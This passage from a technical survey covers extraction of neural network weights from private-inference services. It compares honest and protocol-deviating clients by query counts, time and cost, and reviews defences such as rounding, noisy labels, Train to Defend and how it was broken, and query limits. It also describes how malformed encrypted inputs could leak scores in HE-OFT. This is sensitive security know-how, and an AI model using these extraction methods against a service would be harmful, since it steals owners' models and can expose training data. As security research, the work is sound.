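An honest client has to reach every hidden layer through the network's input. For the second layer of the CIFAR-10 network, Liu and colleagues used about 74 million queries to recover the signatures from 3,000 critical points, although that layer has only 64 weights. Each critical point took nearly 25,000 queries, or about eight for each of the network's 3,072 inputs. The digit network, with 784 inputs, also took about eight queries per input for each critical point. A deviating client can put values directly into the layer before its target, so the number of queries it needs to attack a hidden layer doesn't depend on the size of the network's input.

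Liu and colleagues also showed the value of attacking layers separately by testing their attack in two ways on a digit network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons. When they gave the attack exact copies of all the earlier layers, it recovered at least 93% of the weights that affect the output in each layer beyond the third. When it used queries alone, errors built up, and it stopped at the seventh layer after recovering only 12 of the 16 signatures. SEEK avoids this buildup of errors because it can measure any layer without first copying the others.

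An honest client using current methods cannot recover some weights, however many queries it makes. It learns a neuron's weights at that neuron's critical points. If an earlier neuron is inactive at all of these points, the weight between the two neurons has no effect there, but it still affects the output wherever both are active. Liu and colleagues found eight such weights in the narrower digit network, and doubling the number of critical points to 6,000 recovered none of them. In the full attack, one of these weights affected the output on 11% of inputs. A deviating client could set the earlier neuron to 1 and measure the weight directly.

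### Coarse numbers

Limited precision also hinders a deviating client less than an honest one. Suppose the outgoing weight in the running example were 3.04 and the service rounded its output to one decimal place. If the client silences the neuron and adds 1 after ReLU, the output rises from 1.0 to 4.0, and the weight appears to be 3.0. If it adds 100 instead, the output rises to 305.0, and the client divides the increase of 304 by 100 to get 3.04. An honest client can also take larger steps, but only until it crosses another neuron's kink. A deviating client can hold the other neurons at zero, so the main limit is the size of the protocol's modulus.

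Lehmkuhl and colleagues say their attack recovers the weights perfectly. This is plausible because protocols of this type store weights as whole numbers, so rounding a measurement that is off by less than half a unit gives the exact value. By contrast, attacks that use ordinary queries on deep networks have been shown to work only with precise arithmetic.

### RobPI and the queries needed to fool a network

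In Xue and colleagues' experiments on the image-altering attack in *RobPI*, the client leaves all its shifts at zero. The experiments therefore compare two honest clients, one with a better search method, and the claimed saving of three to eight times doesn't measure what deviation adds.

The reported results also show a smaller saving. When the attack had to make a CIFAR-10 classifier choose a particular wrong class, it used an average of 201.5 queries per image, while the two older attacks used about 302. It also succeeded on 94% of images, compared with 72% and 74% for the older attacks. It therefore needed about 214 queries per fooled image, roughly half as many as they did. When any wrong class would do, all three attacks used about 100 queries per image. These averages are hard to interpret because the experiment limited each image to about 300 queries when the attack had to produce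 a particular class and 100 when any wrong class would do.

A client that tampered could get any label it wanted in one query by adding a large number to its share of that class's logit. But this would change the prediction only in its own run, and wouldn't produce an altered image that fools the network when someone else submits it.

### How long the queries take

A private query now takes from a fraction of a second to several minutes, depending on the model and the protocol. In *Federated Inference* (2026), two parties took 0.07 to 0.13 seconds to run a small fully connected network on ordinary processors, not counting network delays. *SIGuard*, a 2025 system that adds protective noise to predictions, takes 3.29 seconds for the secure inference itself. *FuseFSS* (2026) runs BERT-base on a text of 128 tokens in 1.15 seconds and BERT-large in 3.0 seconds, with a high-end graphics card for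 each party.

Large language models take much longer. According to Zhou and colleagues, the PUMA protocol takes about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Models of this size often have a hidden dimension of 4,096, so if the protocol returned all the logits, an honest client could recover the last layer in about two weeks.

The next table converts query counts into time, using 0.072 seconds per query for the small networks and 3.29 seconds for ResNet-18. The deviating client's figures are projections from the rates above, and all the times assume that queries run one after another.

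| Network and output | Honest client | Deviating client |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, one hidden layer of 128, one number | 3 million queries, 2.5 days | 100,000 queries, 2 hours |
| CIFAR-10, eight hidden layers of 8, ten logits | 930 million queries, 2 years | 3,100 queries, 4 minutes |
| Digits, four hidden layers of 16, labels | 5.3 billion queries, 12 years | 620,000 queries, 12 hours |
| ResNet-18, 1,000 logits | No complete attack known | 22,000 queries, 20 hours |
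| ResNet-18, labels | No complete attack known | 536 million queries, 56 years |

Returning only labels is a substantial defence even against a client that deviates from the protocol. For ResNet-18, it multiplies the number of queries the attack needs by about 24,000, and at one query per second the attack would take 17 years.

Running queries in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the amount of data. The faster hybrid protocol in the comparison by Wei and colleagues sends about 1.1 gigabytes per query for a full image network. At that rate, SEEK's 536 million queries would transfer about 590 petabytes, which would take 15 years over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The 22,000 queries for a service that returns logits would transfer about 24 terabytes, which would take under six hours over the same connection.

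A limit on queries would also hinder an honest client far more than a deviating one. If the service with ten logits allowed each customer 10,000 queries, a deviating client could copy the deep CIFAR-10 network three times, while an honest client would have about 0.001% of the queries it needs to copy it once. To stop the deviating client from copying the whole network, the limit would have to be below 3,100, and ordinary customers might well need more than that.

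### When training a substitute is cheaper

Both clients can also train a substitute, which often takes far fewer queries than solving for the weights. The best substitute trained by Oliynyk and colleagues agreed with a 21-million-parameter classifier on 97% of test images after 45,000 labels. At 3.29 seconds each, those labels would take less than two days to collect. SEEK would need about 960 million queries to recover the same classifier's weights, 21,000 times as many. If the service returns only labels, most deviating clients would therefore have little reason to tamper, unless they needed a copy that reproduced the original's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

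If the service returns many logits, tampering can take less work than training a substitute. At the Muse attack's rate, extracting all of ResNet-18's weights would take about 22,000 queries, half as many as that substitute needed for 97% agreement on a simpler task. The deviating client would also need neither suitable images nor a training run. With only ten logits, extracting the classifier of 21 million parameters would take about 2.1 million queries, and the substitute would again need far fewer.

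For language models, training on the answers may give a poorer copy. Zhou and colleagues cite Gudibande and colleagues, who found that imitation mostly copied a model's style and rarely its factual knowledge or abilities. But the Muse and SEEK experiments used image networks, so there are no measured query counts for recovering a language model's weights by tampering.

Deviating from the protocol adds little if the owner has trained only a new last layer on top of a public network. An honest client can run the public part itself, so it knows the new layer's inputs. If the public part produces 512 numbers and the service returns logits, 513 sufficiently varied queries determine the new layer, and a deviating client would need about as many. Deviating adds much more if the owner has retrained the earlier layers, because an honest client then no longer knows the last layer's inputs.

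Fully homomorphic encryption removes the deviating client's advantage because the client has no shares to change, but it doesn't stop the client from training a substitute model on the predictions it receives. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) reports 8.35 seconds per image for an encrypted ResNet-20 that processes 256 images at a time. A client can collect its training images in advance and send them in batches of 256. At that rate, it would have 45,000 predictions in a little over four days.

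## Whether hiding the weights still matters

Carlini and colleagues ended their 2020 paper with a challenge to the field of secure inference. The field relies on the assumption that a network's outputs don't reveal its weights, they wrote, and "this assumption is false". They concluded that it needs new techniques to keep trained networks secret. A sceptic can go further and argue that hiding the weights gains the owner little:

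1. A client can build an equivalent copy of the network from its outputs.
2. The copy is worth as much to the client as the original weights.
3. The client can afford the queries.
4. Nothing else about the service stops the client.

If all of this is true, the owner pays for slow cryptography that only sends a thief by a longer route.

### What a client can copy, and what the copy is worth

Carlini and colleagues compare networks with ciphers to explain why outputs should be expected to reveal the network. Cryptographers took decades to learn how to design ciphers that withstand an attacker who chooses the inputs and sees the outputs. People who train networks aim for accuracy and don't consider such attacks, so it would be surprising if their networks happened to resist them.

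This is a good reason to expect the attacks to improve, but a network has an easier security standard to meet than a cipher. Cryptographers consider a cipher broken if an attacker can tell its outputs from random ones, while a network's owner loses little until the attacker recovers the parameters or something that works as well. Clients can already recover linear models and small ReLU networks, but nobody has recovered a whole network with many wide layers from ordinary queries. The sceptic's first claim is therefore still a prediction for large networks.

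An equivalent copy is as useful as the original weights for almost every purpose. A substitute trained on the predictions is good enough to run a rival service but less useful for attacking the original, because it makes only some of the same mistakes.

Owners also hide weights to protect the people in their training data. Carlini and colleagues mention attacks that use a network's weights to reconstruct faces or extract credit card numbers from a language model. In *HE-OFT*, Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü (2026) measured a milder risk, that an attacker could tell whether a given record was in the training data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.58 against a complete fine-tuned model that sorts bank customers' requests and 0.69 against one for photographs. It scored 0.48 to 0.50 against copies of the last layer alone, built from 200,000 labels. It did hardly better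 against the last layer's true weights, so the extra risk came from publishing the other fine-tuned weights, which the label queries did not recover.

Wei and colleagues hid the weights of a fraction of the neurons in the first two layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier and published the rest. After 5,000 queries, attackers who had the published weights trained substitutes that were 43 to 44 percentage points more accurate than those trained with all the weights hidden, when the attacker had only the predictions.

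### What the queries cost

In 2016, Google charged at least $0.50 per 1,000 predictions, which gives a rough idea of what each attack would cost on an ordinary web service. Private inference needs far more computation per query, so it would probably cost more.

| Attack | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute for a 21-million-parameter classifier, 97% agreement, from labels | 45,000 | $22.50 |
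| Equivalent copy of a 100,000-parameter network, from numbers | 3 million | $1,500 |
| Weights of ResNet-18, from labels, by a deviating client | 536 million | $268,000 |
| Near-equivalent copy of a 13,500-parameter network, from labels | 5.3 billion | $2.65 million |

The network in the last row recognises handwritten digits, and anyone could train one like it from public data in minutes, so nobody would pay millions of dollars to copy it. A client has to weigh the price of the queries against the cost of building the network. Carlini and colleagues divide that cost into collecting data, trying out many training settings and running the final training. Training a substitute saves the cost of labelling data but still requires a training run, while solving for the weights saves the cost of both.

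The sceptic's third claim is therefore strongest for substitutes, which are easy to build but imperfect, and weakest where a service returns only labels and the client wants an exact copy.

### Scores or labels from an encrypted layer

Kanpak and colleagues measured how much labels protect a linear layer. In their system, HE-OFT, several organisations each fine-tune the same public network on their own data and send a server an encrypted update to the last layer. The server combines the updates without decrypting them, so nobody holds the finished layer in readable form.

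To get a prediction, an organisation runs the earlier layers itself and encrypts the 768 numbers they produce. The server applies the encrypted last layer, and the organisations jointly convert the result so that only the organisation that requested the prediction can decrypt it.

Since the client can choose the 768 numbers, copying this layer from scores is the same problem as copying the lab's risk score, only larger. It takes 769 answers, which Kanpak and colleagues confirmed were enough for a perfect copy. To copy the layer from labels, they sent random queries and fitted a linear model to the answers.

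| Task | Classes | Weights | Queries with scores, for a perfect copy | Queries with labels, for 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, news topics | 4 | 3,072 | 769 | 12,000 |
| DBpedia, encyclopedia entries | 14 | 10,752 | 769 | 50,000 |
| Banking77, customer requests | 77 | 59,136 | 769 | 200,000 |

The label figures roughly follow a simple formula. For C classes, d inputs and a copy that disagrees with the original on a share ε of inputs,

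queries ≈ 0.4 · C · d / ε.

Halving the disagreement therefore doubles the number of queries. For the four news topics and 10% disagreement, the formula gives 0.4 · 4 · 768 / 0.1, or about 12,300 queries.

Returning only the label slows the service for honest clients as well as attackers, because the server has to find the largest score without decrypting any of them. On one processor core, a query about news topics takes 2.6 seconds if the service returns scores and 443 seconds if it returns the label. Collecting 769 sets of scores would take 33 minutes, while collecting 12,000 labels would take two months. Copying the layer therefore takes about 2,700 times as long, partly because it needs sixteen times as many queries but mostly because each answer is slower. Kanpak and colleagues project that a graphics card would reduce the time per label to 56 seconds, and the two months to about eight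 days.

These figures are for a simple attack. A client that wants a near-perfect copy could do better by searching for points on the boundary between two classes and solving for the boundary directly. Each boundary takes 768 points. If the client halves the search interval 20 times per point, three boundaries take about 46,000 queries, plus a few to find their relative scales. In the experiment, about 200,000 random queries gave only 99.3% agreement. Kanpak and colleagues acknowledge that solving for the boundaries would be more efficient than their method.

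### Rounded and deliberately wrong answers

Rounding the outputs barely affects honest users. It stopped the 2020 attack in every trial by Noman and colleagues, but their own attack still worked on small networks by taking larger steps. For models that a client can solve with equations, Tramèr and colleagues note that the client may end up with a truncated version of the model. The client can avoid even this with the lab's risk score. If the lab rounds the score to one decimal place, the client can set a biomarker to 1,000 instead of 1 and divide the change in the score by 1,000. The lab wouldn't notice that the value is medically absurd, because it sees only a ciphertext.

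A server can also give wrong answers at random. Kanpak and colleagues tried this with the news topics, with the server returning the layer's real answer only about 48% of the time. The service's accuracy fell to 37%, below the 49% a client would get by always guessing the most common topic. But a copy fitted to 100,000 of these noisy labels agreed with the hidden layer on 77% of inputs, because fitting averages out the noise over many answers. An honest client gets only one answer, so it suffers the full effect of the noise.

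They also cite a theorem that limits what this defence can achieve. If a server answers wrongly with a fixed probability ρ below one half, extraction takes at most

8 / (1 − 2ρ)²

times as many queries, apart from a logarithmic factor. For two possible answers, the right one comes up more often than the wrong one by a margin of 1 − 2ρ, and the number of samples needed to detect a margin grows with the inverse of its square. With one answer in ten wrong, the factor is 12.5. To raise it to 200, the server would have to spoil four answers in ten for every customer.

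A less damaging option is to draw a slightly different last layer at random for each query, which changes only the answers close to a boundary. Kanpak and colleagues say that an attack that needs more resources already defeats this defence, and they haven't measured how much the defence would reduce accuracy in their system.

### Building resistance into the network

An owner can also change the network itself, rather than its answers, to make the weights harder to recover. *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga, 2020) proposed inserting small "parasitic" networks between the layers. Each passes its input through almost unchanged, so predictions stay nearly the same, but its ReLUs add kinks that the attacker has to find and distinguish from the original network's.

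Chabanne and colleagues train the parasitic network to copy its input with some random noise added. A network trained to copy its input exactly would offer little protection, because it can learn to shift the numbers into the range where ReLU is linear, which leaves its kinks far from any input the attacker is likely to try. Adding noise brings the kinks closer. In their experiments, each parasitic network had four convolutional layers. A hybrid private inference protocol would have to evaluate the extra ReLUs on every query, and ReLUs are the slowest part of the computation.

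Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, avoid that cost by changing only the training. They present their method as the first defence against cryptanalytic extraction, though Chabanne and colleagues had aimed at the same attacks five years earlier. Training normally minimises the network's errors. Kurian and Aysu add a penalty for differences between the weights of selected pairs of neurons:

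total loss = task loss + λ · Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

Here wᵢ and wⱼ are the weight vectors of a pair, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is that similar neurons switch on at nearly the same inputs, so the client measures a mixture of their weights. For example, if neurons with weights (2, 4) and (2, 5) switch on together and both have an outgoing weight of 1, the slope changes by (4, 9), which matches neither weight vector. Protecting the first layer is enough, because the attack needs that layer before it can reach the next.

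Existing attacks failed to extract the protected networks within 48 hours. In an announcement from NC State (2025), where the mechanism was developed, Kurian said, "We know this mechanism works," and Aysu predicted that people would eventually find ways around security measures.

A year later, in November 2026, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the similar neurons switch together, in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*. On six protected digit classifiers, they tried about 1.6 million steps of each size around the critical points. None of the steps of 0.00003 or less made two first-layer neurons switch. Two neurons with similar weights can still switch at different inputs, and a client can then separate them by taking a smaller step.

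The older attack had failed because it assigned two measured weight vectors to the same neuron if enough of their ratios agreed, and for a network with 784 inputs, ten agreements were enough. For a smaller example, suppose that three agreements are enough and the client has measured (1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 4, 6, 12). The first three entries are in the same proportion, so the rule treats the two vectors as one neuron, although doubling the first vector gives 8 in the last place instead of 12. In the protected networks, mistakes like this affected every neuron in the first layer.

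Wu and colleagues replaced the rule with one they call SimBreak. It finds the single multiplier that best aligns two vectors across all their entries, and accepts a match only if the aligned vectors differ little and the neurons' constants agree under the same multiplier. The share of first-layer signatures recovered rose from 0% to 100% on all six networks, with relative errors of at most about two parts in ten million.

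The tests go no further than the signatures of the first layer, and no layer had more than 64 neurons. But the defence relies on protecting that first layer, so once a client gets past it, the rest is an ordinary network.

Combining this training with rounded outputs might work better, because rounding forces the client to take larger steps. With steps of 0.001, some neurons did switch together, but on at most 3.4% of steps. Wu and colleagues did not test altered outputs, so the effect of the combination is unknown.

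### A server that can't read its queries

Owners of ordinary prediction services can watch for suspicious queries. Kanpak and colleagues list four defences that depend on the server seeing the input:

- The server can check whether a customer's queries look like a systematic sweep.
- It can give misleading answers to inputs that don't resemble ordinary data.
- It can make a client solve a computational puzzle before each answer, and set harder puzzles for more suspicious queries.
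- It can watermark the network by using a secret key and the input to decide which answers to change. A copy trained on those answers would carry a trace that the owner could recognise later.

A private inference server can't read its queries, so it can't use these defences without changing them. The sceptic's fourth claim is therefore closer to the truth for private inference than for an ordinary web service.

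The server could still run some of these checks without reading the query. HE-OFT already finds the largest score under encryption, and a server could in principle test an input under encryption too and use the encrypted result to change the answer, though this would slow every query. Blocking a customer or setting a harder puzzle would be more difficult, because the server would have to learn the result of the test.

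### Setting a limit on queries

A server can count queries even when they are encrypted, so it can limit them. A limit is also fairer than random errors, because it barely affects a customer who asks a few questions but stops one who asks 100,000.

Kanpak and colleagues calculate the query limit needed if up to nine of ten organisations pool their answers. To keep the nine below 90% agreement on the news topics, each would have to stay below about 1,300 queries, which keeps their total just under 12,000. For the 77 kinds of bank request, the limit is about 22,000 each. A layer with fewer classes is easier to copy, so it needs a stricter limit.

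Such a limit has to cover the model's whole life rather than reset each day or month, because a client can save old answers and add to them later. A hospital or bank with a steady stream of cases might use up 1,300 queries quickly. The calculation also assumes a fixed group of known members. A public service would have to stop clients from getting around the limit by opening new accounts.

A query limit also requires someone to count the queries. In an ordinary service, the owner runs the server and has good reason to count them. HE-OFT's server is run by an outside party, which could collude with a client and ignore the limit. If decryption needs only some of the organisations, a client can also spread its queries over different groups so that none of them sees the full number. Kanpak and colleagues recommend either involving every organisation in every answer or using a separate counter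 that all of them trust.

Their system also needs to limit repeated queries to protect the decryption key. Each answer contains a little fresh noise that helps hide the key. A client that sent the same query about 500,000 times and shared the results with a corrupt server could average out the noise and recover the key. They therefore recommend rejecting exact repeats and adding much more noise, which wouldn't change the labels.

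### The case for hiding them anyway

Wei and colleagues, who designed Gecko, treat the class probabilities that a protocol outputs as "an intended API disclosure, not a breach", and do not think the protocol has failed if those outputs can be used to copy the network. They aim to make the network no easier for a client to copy through Gecko than through an ordinary service.

Gecko subtracts the average from the logits before returning them. If they are 2, 5 and 2, the client gets −1, 2 and −1. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the class probabilities, so the client can still compute them, but it doesn't learn the original average.

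Gecko's clients run a public network themselves, and Wei and colleagues tested whether this helps an attacker. In their attacks, reusing the exposed parts didn't help. With 6,400 queries, an attacker that retrained the whole substitute model reached 85.7% accuracy. One that kept the public network fixed reached 83.4%, and one that also kept Gecko's method of compressing the network's features reached only 55.8%. But Wei and colleagues assumed that clients submit only features computed from real inputs, which the server can't check under encryption.

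"No added exposure" is a sensible standard for a protocol. Narasimhan similarly distinguishes between encryption, which protects the computation, and the protocol's design, which determines what the parties learn. But a service can meet the standard even if its predictions alone make the network easy to copy, so meeting it doesn't show that the network is safe.

Private inference also protects the client's input, but this can't justify the overhead if the weights aren't worth hiding. The owner could then publish the network, and clients could run it on their own computers without showing their data to anyone. For clients with too little computing power, a server could still compute the linear layers and leave ReLU to the client, as Safhire does, but without the shuffling. This would remove most of the work in the non-linear layers. Much of the overhead of hybrid protocols therefore comes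 from hiding the weights and the data at the same time.

For an owner who wants to keep the weights secret, the realistic alternative to private inference is an ordinary web service, which hides the weights just as well but lets the owner see every input. With private inference, the owner can't monitor queries, but clients can use the network on data they would never upload, and the owner doesn't have to store or protect that data.

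Protection against tampering matters to an owner that relies on a query limit, because a client that tampers with its shares may be able to copy the network with far fewer queries than an honest client would need. Unless the protocol prevents tampering, the owner can't base the limit on the number of queries an honest client would need to copy the network.

Kanpak and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for HE-OFT. If the server is honest, clients that cheat learn essentially nothing about an honest client's data beyond what their allowed number of labels reveals. But the proof assumes that every encrypted query is well formed, and a cheating client could send a malformed one even though it has no shares to change.

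To compare two scores under encryption, the server uses a polynomial that approximates the sign of their difference, but the approximation works only within a certain range. For example, applying (3x − x³)/2 repeatedly moves any x between 0 and 1 towards 1, and any x between −1 and 0 towards −1. If a client sends numbers so large that x is 3, a single application gives −9, and the client can work out from this that x was 3. A service meant to return only labels would then leak information about the scores, and 769 sets of scores are enough to copy the whole layer. A zero-knowledge proof from the client that its numbers are within range would prevent this, but HE-OFT doesn't include such proofs.
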